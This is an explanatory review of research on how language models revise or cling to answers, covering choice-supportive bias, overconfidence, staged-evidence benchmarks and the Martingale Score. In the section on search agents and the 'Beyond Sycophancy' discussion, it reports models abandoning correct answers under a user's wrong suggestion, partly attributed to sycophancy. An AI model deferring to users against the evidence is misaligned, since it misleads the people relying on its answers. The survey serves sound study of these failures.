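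They then repeated the question in a new context, followed by either Gemma's own earlier answer or "xx". They also told Gemma that another language model, trained on the same data, had answered the question, and gave this adviser's accuracy, from 50% (no better than guessing) to 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it, or appeared only as "xx". They had invented the adviser, so they could pair any answer with any accuracy. Gemma then gave a final answer. They used 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations of display, advice and accuracy.

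Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. After opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer but changed a hidden one about 12% of the time. Some of these changes are unavoidable, because Gemma's answers were sampled at random according to their probabilities, and small differences in a prompt can shift those probabilities.

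Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it. Without advice, Gemma's final confidence almost exactly matched an ideal observer's when the answer was hidden, but was 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible. The first answer came from Gemma's own knowledge of the city, so reading it again added no evidence. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, meaning greater confidence in an answer because one has already given it. Psychologists use the term for people who credit the options they chose with more good features than those options had. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* reports, from tests of 19 models, that language models can also favour their earlier choices.

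### Copying, context and ownership

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was simply repeating the visible letter without considering the question again. They asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it must have taken the question into account.

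Gemma still kept a quarter of the planted answers to a question it could answer perfectly. Advice that supported the wrong answer may account for some of these. Copying the visible letter could also have more influence on the latitude questions, where Gemma's knowledge is less certain.

Gemma might instead rely more on information in its context than on facts it has to recall from training. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and Gemma's first answer were in the same context. Gemma still changed its answer less often when its first answer was visible than when it wasn't (17.2% against 33.2%). This 16-point difference is a little smaller than the 19 points for real cities, and the paper contradicts itself on whether the reduction is significant. Either way, the bias doesn't seem to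 depend on recalling facts from training. But a model can read its last answer more easily than it can find one city among 400, so ease of access might contribute to the bias.

Finally, the researchers told Gemma that the original answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed that answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues take this as support for a drive for self-consistency rather than anchoring on any earlier answer.

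### Opposing advice moves confidence too far

Gemma's reluctance to change a visible answer makes it look stubborn. The comparison with an ideal observer also revealed the opposite error.

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Because the adviser is right seven times for every three times it is wrong, the odds should fall to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1. An ideal observer would therefore lower its confidence to 63% and keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, disagreeing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's on average. A drop that large would take Gemma from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as the ideal observer's.

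With two options, an ideal observer changes its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the observer's confidence in that answer. Gemma kept its answer only when its confidence was far higher than the adviser's accuracy.

| Accuracy of opposing adviser | Ideal observer keeps its answer above | Gemma usually kept its answer above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
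| 60% | 60% confidence | 92% confidence |
| 70% | 70% confidence | 96% confidence |

*Results from Kumaran and colleagues with the first answer hidden.*

Gemma's behavior in the top row is the hardest to justify. An adviser that is right half the time on a two-way question provides no information, yet Gemma usually chose the adviser's answer over its own unless it had been at least 77% confident.

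Kumaran and colleagues describe this as hypersensitivity to contradictory information. But because Gemma's first answer was hidden in these trials, nothing in the prompt showed that the adviser disagreed with it. Gemma may instead have given too much weight to whichever option the adviser named. The smaller effect of agreement doesn't exclude this, because a confidence of 75% has less room to rise than to fall. If a model with 75% confidence treats advice that is 70% accurate as evidence of 10 to 1 instead of 7 to 3, its confidence will move 1.7 times as far as it should after agreement and 2.8 times as far after disagreement. This could explain part of the gap between 1.1 and 2.58, though probably not all of it.

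When its first answer was visible, Gemma was 9 points overconfident instead of 30 points underconfident, because the extra confidence from the visible answer more than offset the excessive effect of the advice. The same comparison in other models gave mixed results.

| Model | Changed a hidden answer | Changed a visible answer | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
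| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −34 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −31 | −25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured | not measured |

*Results after opposing advice. The errors are average percentage points above or below an ideal observer's confidence in the first answer.*

The fall from 85.0% to 39.2% does not measure lock-in, because 85.0% was far too high. Of the three models whose confidence the researchers could measure, only Gemma 3 12B was noticeably overconfident after opposing advice, and only modestly. GPT-4o lost far too much confidence even when it could see its answer. Without advice, however, it changed only 0.7% of visible answers, compared with 35.2% of hidden ones, so it had a choice-supportive bias that opposing advice overwhelmed. A fifth model, from DeepSeek, could not use the advice properly and changed its answer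 more often when the adviser agreed with it.

The pattern extends beyond questions about latitude. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on four-option factual questions, using Gemma's initial confidence, the advice it received and whether it could see its earlier answer. The fitted model then closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on mathematics problems.

### How far the results match Kruglanski's crossover

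In the jury experiments, a noisy printer made people with a legal analysis harder to persuade and tended to make those without one easier to persuade. Gemma's results look similar at first, because it resists advice when it can see its earlier answer and yields to it when it can't.

However, hiding Gemma's answer didn't remove what it had learned in training, so it could work out the latitude again. Its initial confidence still predicted whether it would change a hidden answer. Jurors without the analysis had little basis for an opinion, so Gemma was more like a juror who had read the analysis but forgotten their verdict.

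Kumaran and colleagues also never varied how hard or unpleasant it was to keep thinking, so their experiment had no counterpart to the printer. They measured only the difference between showing the model its earlier answer and hiding it, which many theories besides Kruglanski's would predict.

Gemma's response to the advice doesn't look like freezing, either. After the researchers allowed for the general boost from seeing the first answer, opposing advice still moved Gemma's confidence twice as far as it should have. More accurate advisers also changed Gemma's answer more often, and the strength of this relationship did not differ significantly between visible and hidden answers. The visible answer seems to have acted as extra evidence for the first choice, without making Gemma ignore the advice that followed.

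The invented cities would allow a closer test. Researchers could give the model a basis for an opinion by including the list of latitudes, or withhold that basis by leaving the list out. In some trials, they could also surround the question with irrelevant text to make it harder to process. A crossover would mean that this text made the model harder to persuade with the list and easier to persuade without it.

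### Whether the label "your answer" reveals a drive for consistency

The attribution control is the best evidence that the supposed author matters, but its prompt changed more than the author. It also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which Gemma never received about its own answers. A model that discounts sources of unknown reliability would behave the same way without any drive for consistency. A fairer comparison would state the same accuracy for Gemma and the other model.

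In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. They then planted a position the model had not favoured and varied only its supposed source, describing it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted position in 91% of cases when told it was its own answer, 44% when told it was the user's and 17% when told it was another AI's. GPT-4o had never given that answer, so the higher rate came from being told the answer was its own, not from defending a conclusion it had reached.

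Much of the effect came from the word "your". In a smaller test, GPT-4o adopted 81% of planted positions when the prompt included both "Note that" and "your", but only 13% without "your" and 24% without "Note that". For Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.7 Max, "your" was enough by itself.

The effect is much weaker in most newer models. The gap between positions attributed to the model and those attributed to another AI was 74 points for GPT-4o, but 27 for Qwen 3.7 Max and only 5 for GPT-5.4. The dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so a model that adopts a planted position isn't necessarily mistaken about the dilemma. But an ideal observer would hardly change its view because of a false statement about its earlier answer.

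If models had a drive to be consistent with themselves, they should be harder to argue out of a position they take to be their own. Wang and Koch tested this by waiting until a model had adopted a planted position, then giving it an argument for its original answer. GPT-4o kept about 24% of the planted positions, whichever source the prompt had named. This counts against a drive for consistency, although the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the few positions GPT-4o accepted from another AI were probably the ones it found most plausible, which may have made them easier to keep.

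Telling a model that it wrote an argument for a different answer can also make it abandon its own. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models arguments for wrong options on exam questions they had answered correctly. In some trials, the prompt added that the model had written the argument itself in an earlier session. This was true, but the researchers didn't mention that they had instructed it to argue for that option. With this addition, all seven models changed their answers more often, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate, for example, rose from 23.4% to 30.4%.

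A drive to stand by one's first answer wouldn't predict this increase. A more general drive for consistency could fit it, since both the answer and the argument are presented as the model's own, but it wouldn't predict which one the model would follow. The results make more sense if models treat their own output as a fairly reliable source. They would then give more weight to whatever the prompt attributes to them, whether it is their first answer or an argument against it.

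Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar effect on confidence. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions and presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, either in the model's own message or in the user's. They then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the measure, when the answer appeared as the model's own. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a newer model, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

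Sycophancy should have had the opposite effect, because it would make a model favour the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model trusts its own answer because it assumes it would otherwise have given a different one. This is an inference about reliability and does not require a wish to be consistent. The assumption was often false here, because the researchers presented every option as the model's answer, including ones it would not have chosen. Only one of the four options could be right, so confidence in them should have totalled 100%. The models' average confidence totalled 198% to 315% when the options appeared as their own answers, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

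The wording may have contributed to the difference. In at least one version, the researchers asked about "your answer" when it appeared as the model's own and "the answer" when it came from the user, and Wang and Koch's results suggest that the word "your" has an effect of its own. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model rates an answer higher because it really chose it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes a test for this, in which a model rates all the options, picks one and rates them again. Researchers then compare the rise in the chosen option's rating with the rise for other options they have filled in.

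Whatever the cause, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that users can get a more accurate estimate by presenting the model's answer as their own. This also helped on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options, though usually by less.

### What stated confidence tracks

A model can state higher confidence in its answer without estimating that the answer is more likely to be correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and then, in a separate prompt, state how likely their answer was to be correct. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Commitment in this study means willingness to stand by an answer, regardless of how much evidence the model has seen, so it differs from early commitment.

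Two tests compare how well stated confidence predicts whether the model gives an answer to the user and whether that answer is correct. The first takes one answer the model gave and one it withheld, and checks which had the higher stated confidence. The second does the same with a correct and an incorrect answer. Random confidence would score 50% on either test. Averaged over models, question sets and prompts, stated confidence scored 16 percentage points higher on the first test than on the second. The gap was about as large in models that write a reasoning trace before answering. In models that answer directly, token probabilities did about equally well on both tests.

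Even if stated confidence were a genuine but imperfect estimate of correctness, it would predict a model's decisions somewhat better than it predicted correctness. For example, if a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, that confidence perfectly predicts its decisions, however many of its answers are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the typical case, what remained still picked out the answers the model stood by 64% of the time, but the correct ones only 49% of the time.

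If a model decides whether to stand by an answer by comparing its confidence with a fixed threshold, any noise in that confidence will also affect the decision. Kumaran argues that a noisy estimate of correctness would have left a remainder that predicted neither correctness nor the decision, which isn't quite right, because in this case the remainder would predict the decision. Kumaran's results could therefore come from a separate signal of readiness to stand by an answer, or from errors in confidence that carry over to the later decision. In either case, part of a model's stated confidence predicts what the model will do but not whether it is right.

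This complicates Atwell and colleagues' preference for stated percentages. Even well-calibrated percentages may separate correct answers from incorrect ones poorly. When Kumaran tested models that answer directly, token probabilities identified the correct answer 62 to 80% of the time, compared with 51 to 68% for stated confidence. In models that write a reasoning trace, neither measure was consistently better, perhaps because the trace usually settles the answer before the model writes its final token.

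The choice-supportive bias in Gemma doesn't depend on stated confidence, since Kumaran and colleagues measured it with token probabilities and also found it in how often Gemma changed its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' models gave higher percentages to their own answers, but this result is more ambiguous because it may partly reflect a greater readiness to stand by those answers. The study did not test whether the models would also have been less likely to change them.

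## Experiments in which evidence arrives in stages

Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma one piece of advice after its first answer. In real investigations, many clues usually arrive over a longer period, and a model that freezes would be expected to keep its explanation while the evidence against it builds up. Researchers can test this by giving a model the evidence in batches and asking for an answer after each batch.

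### Naming the group behind a cyberattack

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026) tested eight models on 50 cases each, asking them to name the group behind a cyberattack. Each case had 15 to 25 clues about the group's motives, techniques and past attacks, which arrived in a fixed order over four to six turns. After each batch of clues, the model named one group, with the earlier clues and its own earlier answers still in context.

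In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same group at every turn. Between the first turn and the last, the answer changed from wrong to right in seven episodes and from right to wrong in two. Accuracy rose from 40% to 44% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate model, and from 24% to 30% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The other six models were as accurate at the last turn as at the first.

The models' first answers were right in only 74 episodes, and in at least 242 of the 314 episodes without a change, the model named the same wrong group from start to finish. This is lock-in only if the later clues warranted a different answer.

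Salimi and colleagues conclude that the models anchored on their first explanation, but the experiment does not rule out other causes. Nobody calculated how much each batch should have changed an ideal observer's beliefs. Many groups use the same techniques, such as phishing emails, so some later clues may have had likelihood ratios close to 1. A model may also have known too little about the right group to recognise it, however many clues it saw.

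The experiments didn't include a test with the clues in reverse order or one in which a model saw the whole case at once. The second test would be especially useful. If models did no better with the whole case than with the first batch of clues, the problem would be weak clues or missing knowledge. If they did much better, the problem would be the staged delivery.

Each model attempted each case only once. The researchers switched off extended reasoning, except in Gemini 3.8 Flash, where it can't be switched off, so they set it to the minimum. Models that reason at length might have revised their answers more. Seeing their own earlier answers may also have made the models less likely to change them, as it did with Gemma. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B changed its answer in 48% of episodes but never ended on the right group, so frequent changes were not a sign of good judgement.

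### Whether models understand the evidence against them

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) investigated why models misjudge evidence they have already gathered, using simulated organisms that each had 20 invented genes and a hidden fault. Seven models looked for the fault by raising, lowering or blocking genes and observing the effects. The researchers had programmed the organisms, so they could calculate the result of every experiment under every possible fault.

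In 43 of the 60 organisms, some available experiment could distinguish the true fault from a rival that fitted the first observations. The models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, usually long before they gave a diagnosis, but only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct. One model tested a gene called G008 in three ways, and all three results fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008. But 14 experiments later, the model diagnosed a fault in G008.

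Follow-up tests suggest that this apparent freezing comes from trouble working out what each hypothesis predicts. The researchers gave the models two possible faults, the result each one predicted and the actual result, and told them which fault was their current hypothesis. Six of the seven models were then almost always right about whether to keep or drop the hypothesis. When they had to find the decisive result in a full record of experiments, they still chose the right fault 88 to 100% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 51% and 74% when the researchers stopped supplying the predictions.

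The models could therefore give up a hypothesis, but they often couldn't work out what it predicted, so they couldn't judge how strongly a result counted against it. They also made the opposite mistake of treating uninformative results as evidence. When both faults predicted practically the same result, the models recognised that it was uninformative only 30 to 53% of the time. The follow-up tests don't completely rule out freezing, because the researchers assigned the hypotheses, and a model might hold on more firmly to one it had reached itself.

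### Calling a conclusion weaker but keeping it

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) asked models about the evidence and the conclusion separately. Their conversations involve general rules with exceptions. For example, if birds normally fly and Pip is a bird, a model should conclude that Pip flies, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Pip is a penguin. The researchers replaced words like "bird" and "penguin" with meaningless ones so that models couldn't rely on memory. After each new fact, the model said whether the conclusion held (yes, no or unknown), and then whether the fact had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference.

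The researchers looked at the turns where the model had just accepted the conclusion. They compared its accuracy after a supporting fact, when it should keep its answer, with its accuracy after a fact that defeated the conclusion, when it should change its answer. They call the difference the bias gap.

| Model | Bias gap, in percentage points | Kept its first answer when the correct one changed |
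|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 43% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67 | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B with a reasoning trace | 1 | 3% |

*Selected results from Sadhu and colleagues for general rules with exceptions.*

GPT-5.1 answered correctly for only 3.5% of the defeating facts. GPT-5 mini answered correctly for 20%, although it correctly classified 95% of them as weakening the conclusion. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly for 15% and classified 85% correctly. These models seem to have identified what the evidence meant without using it in their answers, which is closer to freezing than anything Gogleva and colleagues found.

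Someone can call a conclusion weaker and still accept it without contradiction, as the ideal observer does when its confidence in A falls from 80% to 67%. In these conversations, though, the exceptions defeated the conclusion outright. A more serious problem is that the models' accuracy in labelling the facts depended on the order of the questions. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about each fact's effect first, Gemma 4 31B recognised only 26% of the weakening facts, down from 97%. Three of the other four models they retested also did much worse. The change also exposed a bias in another Gemma 4 model, whose gap rose from about zero to 26 points.

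The bias gap may have a simpler explanation than attachment to a belief. A model that repeated its last answer without using the new fact would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one. To rule this out, researchers could give a fresh model all the same facts at once. If it also failed to apply the exception, the earlier answer would not be the cause. GPT-5 mini had a large gap but almost never kept its first answer throughout, so a large gap need not mean lasting lock-in. It may have changed its answer a turn late, or moved to "unknown" when the correct answer was "no".

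The gap was also smaller when the conversations were about properties that members of a category inherit. GPT-5.1's gap fell to 25 points and GPT-5 mini's disappeared. These problems were easier for the models, and under Kruglanski's theory the gap should be smaller on easier problems because they require less effort, but models also make fewer mistakes of every kind on them. The clearest result is for Qwen3 32B, whose gap fell from 67 points to 1 when it wrote a reasoning trace, so working through the problem was enough to overcome whatever had held its answers in place.

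### Testing a rule by confirming it

People may also hold on to an explanation because they never look for evidence that could refute it. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three numbers. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People who guess "even numbers that go up by two" and try 8, 10, 12 will hear that it fits, and can continue indefinitely without finding their mistake. Trying 1, 2, 3 would reveal it. Only six people got the rule right the first time they announced one, though 21 eventually found it.

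Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave models a similar game with various rules. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule. The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without a reasoning trace, and counted these as eleven. All eleven mostly proposed numbers that fitted their own guess. Only about 12 to 42% of their tests used numbers that did not fit it, and they found the rule in 6% to 73% of games.

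The researchers then borrowed two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In the first, the player is told to pick a property of the last three numbers and propose numbers that are opposite in that respect. In the second, the player is asked to find two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that don't, so that a "no" becomes an example of the second rule instead of a failure. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the remedies raised the average rate of discovery from 42% to 56%.

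Those averages match the results of the six models that wrote a reasoning trace. The other five found the rule 19% of the time without a remedy, 25% when they thought in opposites, and 13% when they had to track two rules. The remedies seem to help models that can reason about the instruction before acting on it.

Proposing numbers that fit one's guess can be useful. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "numbers that go up by two", then 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but breaks the rule, which shows that the guess is wrong. Psychologists have made this point about Wason's study, and Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge it. The hidden rules in their own study were mostly broad, which made such tests less useful, but a player can't know that in advance.

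The preference for confirming tests also explains only part of the models' failures. Qwen3 32B found 41% of the rules with a reasoning trace and 33% without one, even though a smaller share of its tests went against its guess when it used the trace. The study measures how models choose evidence, so it provides less evidence about whether they give up a guess once they learn it is wrong. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that models in another discovery task often settled on an early hypothesis and read new results as support for it.

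More recent models vary widely in how they search. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had ten models answer questions about fictional facts by searching a small set of documents. In some trials, the user first suggested a wrong answer. The suggestion lowered accuracy by about 42 points in GPT-5.6 Sol and 44 in GPT-5.6 Luna, and both models retrieved evidence against it much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 retrieved such evidence as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 15 points. The suggestion had no detectable effect on the accuracy of Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the suggestion came from the user, the losses in the other models may be partly due to sycophancy.

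### Confidence that rises under opposition

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) found that opposition can even make a model more confident. Ten models held 60 three-round debates, and after every speech, each model privately rated its chance of winning. Average confidence rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches, which the models wrote without seeing their opponent's, to 83.3% by the end.

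Debate is zero-sum, so the two debaters' chances of winning must add up to 100% and their average confidence should stay at 50%. Differences in skill can't explain confidence above 50%, because confidence also rose from 64.1% to 75.2% when models debated identical copies of themselves. Even when the researchers told the models that their chance was exactly 50%, their confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. An ideal observer can't expect its own confidence to rise in this way. The Martingale Score, which measures whether a model's changes of belief are predictable, rests on the same principle.

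The debates are weaker evidence of freezing than of overconfidence. The researchers assigned the sides, so the models were not defending conclusions they had reached. The models also rated their chances of winning, not which side was right, and a model could rate its chances highly even if it judged the other side to be right. The format may also have raised confidence, because each debater rated its chances after giving its own speech in a round but before seeing its opponent's. College debaters in an earlier study were overconfident as well, putting their chances of winning at 65% on average. People assigned to one side of a debate want that side to win, which is closer to a need for specific closure than to the nonspecific need that Kruglanski's experiments manipulated.

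### Beliefs that drift

Other experiments found that models change their positions easily. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measured a model's positions before and after it debated another model, heard that model try to persuade it, or read long texts. The debates and persuasion were about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after ten rounds of debate and 72.7% after one-sided, information-based persuasion. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% and 27.2%, respectively.

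Reading had a smaller effect, in a task where no one tried to persuade the model. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading up to 80,000 words by authors with a clear political leaning, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. Jiayi Geng, one of the researchers, explains in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) that the models moved towards the views they had read, whether conservative or progressive. Geng adds that more capable models often moved further, perhaps because they take in more of a long text.

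A model that moves towards whichever book it has just read may not be responding well to evidence, even though it isn't frozen. Moral and political questions have no agreed likelihood ratios, so nobody can say how many of these changes were too large. A persuasive argument may deserve some weight, but a long book by one side is a selective sample of the arguments, and an ideal observer would allow for that.

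The contrast with the cyberattack cases may be partly due to differences in context. In those cases, the context included the model's own earlier answers at every turn, whereas in the reading task it consisted of someone else's text, and the model's position was first measured with an empty context. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters.

### Which evidence counts most

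A model that freezes should give early evidence more weight than late evidence. Igoe and colleagues tested this by placing the same experimental result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten, with neutral material in the other places. In four of the models, the result changed the stated probability more when it came first.

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) tested seven models by showing them a series of letters, one per turn, and asking which of two letters had appeared more often. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the most influence, and the first had only slightly more than those in the middle. When the models used a reasoning trace, they recounted the letters and gave nearly equal weight to all of them.

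In the letter task, the researchers filled in the word "WAIT" as the model's reply at every turn before the last, so the model never gave an interim answer. In the cyberattack cases, the models had to name a group each time. Having to answer along the way may make models keep an early conclusion, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to show this. Researchers could test this by rerunning the cyberattack cases and asking for an answer only at the end.

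Order also matters more when a model has to gather evidence for itself. Xiao and Yu gave their search agents a first page of results with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the misleading document first made nine of the ten models adopt the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When they put the full text of all the evidence in the prompt, they detected an effect of order in only one model, Qwen3-Next. The two conditions differ in more than whether the model has to search, but the result suggests that many current models can weigh the evidence evenly once they have read it.

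Records of which documents the agents opened help separate stopping early from failing to revise. When the misleading document was listed first, Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the document supporting the right answer, but it adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the trials where it didn't open that document. Its errors came from ending the search too soon, which resembles seizing. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of the trials where it had opened the correct document, which looks more like freezing. Even an ideal observer may be undecided with one document on each side, but it shouldn't favour the document listed first.

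The same researchers tested whether agents persist with a failing line of search by starting some trials with a record of ten fruitless steps and others with an equally long record of neutral work. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive approach 63.5 percentage points less often after the fruitless steps than after neutral work, and the eight other models tested switched 0 to 17 points less often. Describing the fruitless work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference. People tend to persist more when they feel responsible for a failing plan, so this result counts against the idea that the agents persisted to justify their own past effort. They may simply have continued the pattern in the record.

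Larger models also tend to depend less on the order of the evidence, while smaller ones stay closer to their initial answers. Greater size doesn't reduce every kind of inertia, though. In Sadhu and colleagues' experiment with conversations about rules with exceptions, Llama 3.1 70B had a bias gap of 55 points, compared with 22 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

### When to revise, hold or ignore

Just as a test with only invalid challenges rewards stubbornness, one with only valid challenges rewards giving in. *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?* used both kinds and combined the results into a single measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general preference for one response:

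*d′* = *Z*(share of wrong answers revised after valid criticism) − *Z*(share of right answers revised after invalid criticism)

*Z* converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that revises equally often after both kinds of criticism scores zero, whether it always revises or never does.

| Model | Wrong answers revised | Right answers revised | *d′* |
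|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 99% | 82% | 1.55 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 99% | 87% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92% | 36% | 1.79 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 93% | 38% | 1.82 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 64% | 10% | 1.64 |

*Results for five of the six models, on 969 questions about science and common sense.*

Gemma 4 26B-A4B would look the best in the table if the test used only invalid criticism, and Qwen3.5 0.8B would if it used only valid criticism. Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 9B score highest when both kinds are counted, although the differences among the top few models are within the margin of error.

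Even this design has a weakness, because the valid criticism always followed a wrong answer and the invalid criticism always followed a right one. Models are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so a model that revised whenever it was unsure would get a positive score even if it ignored the criticism. Adding invalid criticism of wrong answers would show how much the quality of the criticism matters.

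*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also gives models evidence they should ignore. Each puzzle has a short list of possible answers, so a program can calculate exactly which ones remain possible at each turn. In one puzzle, six faults could explain why a circuit isn't working. Measuring a current in the main wire leaves four, measuring none through one resistor leaves two, and measuring a voltage across that resistor leaves one. If a later message corrects the second reading, the model has to put back on the list any faults that only the mistaken reading had ruled out.

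The researchers distinguish three failures. A model may change a correct list when new evidence is redundant, fail to reach the new correct list after a correction, or change its answer because of an irrelevant message, such as an appeal to authority. They gave each case to the model three times and counted a failure if any attempt went wrong, which raises the reported rates. If attempts were independent, a failure rate of 60% would mean about 26% of single attempts failed.

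| Failure | Number rules, before → after training | Circuits, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the list when it should have stayed the same | 47% → 6% | 43% → 20% |
| Failed to reach the new list after a correction | 60% → 8% | 63% → 21% |
| Changed its answer because of an irrelevant message | 84% → 19% | 95% → 35% |

*Failure rates of Qwen3.5 9B, which the researchers trained only on the number rules.*

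Before training, irrelevant messages misled the model most easily. It failed somewhat more often after corrections than after redundant evidence, which is consistent with freezing, but a wrong list after a correction isn't always the old list, so these errors aren't necessarily freezing. The model failed to revise more often when the correction came later, and it made more unwarranted changes as redundant evidence accumulated. Both trends suggest that the model was losing track of a long conversation, whereas freezing would explain only the first.

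Instructions to keep track of the evidence and reconsider every possibility helped this model little, and sometimes made it worse. Training worked much better. Xu and colleagues rewarded the model according to how closely its list matched the correct one, and its performance improved even on the circuits and irrelevant messages, which it had not seen in training. If the model had learned only to change its answers more readily, it would have become worse at leaving the list alone when a message was irrelevant.

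*AGM-Bench*, which tests models against a standard logical theory of rational belief change, also found that models revise their beliefs both too little and too much. When seven leading models had to make several revisions in a row, they kept information that had been withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. A tendency to freeze could explain why they kept withdrawn information, but not why they dropped unaffected beliefs. Models trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, were better at a single revision but deteriorated faster over a series of revisions.

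## Measuring whether a model's changes of belief are predictable

Judging whether a revision is too small usually requires knowing how strong the new evidence was, which nobody had calculated for many of the staged tests. A property of Bayesian updating offers a way around this problem. An ideal observer often changes its beliefs, but the average change it expects is always zero. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it would already have reason to be more confident today. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

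Suppose an ideal observer is 80% confident in explanation A and is about to see a clue that points to the true explanation four times out of five. The clue will favour A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and confidence will then rise to 94%. In the other 32% of cases, it will fall to 50%. A rise is more likely than a fall, but the fall is about twice as large, so the average confidence after the clue is still 80%.

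The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates a violation of this rule with the confessor Friedrich Spee's account of the witch trials. Fleeing counted as proof of an accused woman's guilt, and so did staying, because the devil had supposedly detained her. Someone who will become more certain whatever happens should already be more certain.

The rule also applies when a reasoner changes its beliefs by thinking for longer, without new observations. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves a version of it for an idealised reasoner whose present beliefs come, in time, to match the beliefs it expects to hold later. This matters for language models because the main study of them looked at how their beliefs change while they reason.

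### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measurement. They record a model's starting belief on many questions and how much each belief then changes, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant

The slope, *M*, is the Martingale Score. Suppose four beliefs start at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and change by −0.04, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.04. The starting beliefs average 0.5. Multiplying each starting belief's distance from 0.5 by its change and adding the results gives 0.026. The squared distances add up to 0.20, so the slope is 0.026 ÷ 0.20, or 0.13. On average, then, a belief that starts 10 percentage points higher shifts upward by 1.3 points more.

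He et al. call a positive score belief entrenchment, because beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. The first example shows how this relates to giving evidence too little weight. The observer's clue favors or disfavors A by 4 to 1.

| Weight given to the clue | Belief if it favours A | Belief if it favours B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 89% | 67% | +1.8 points |
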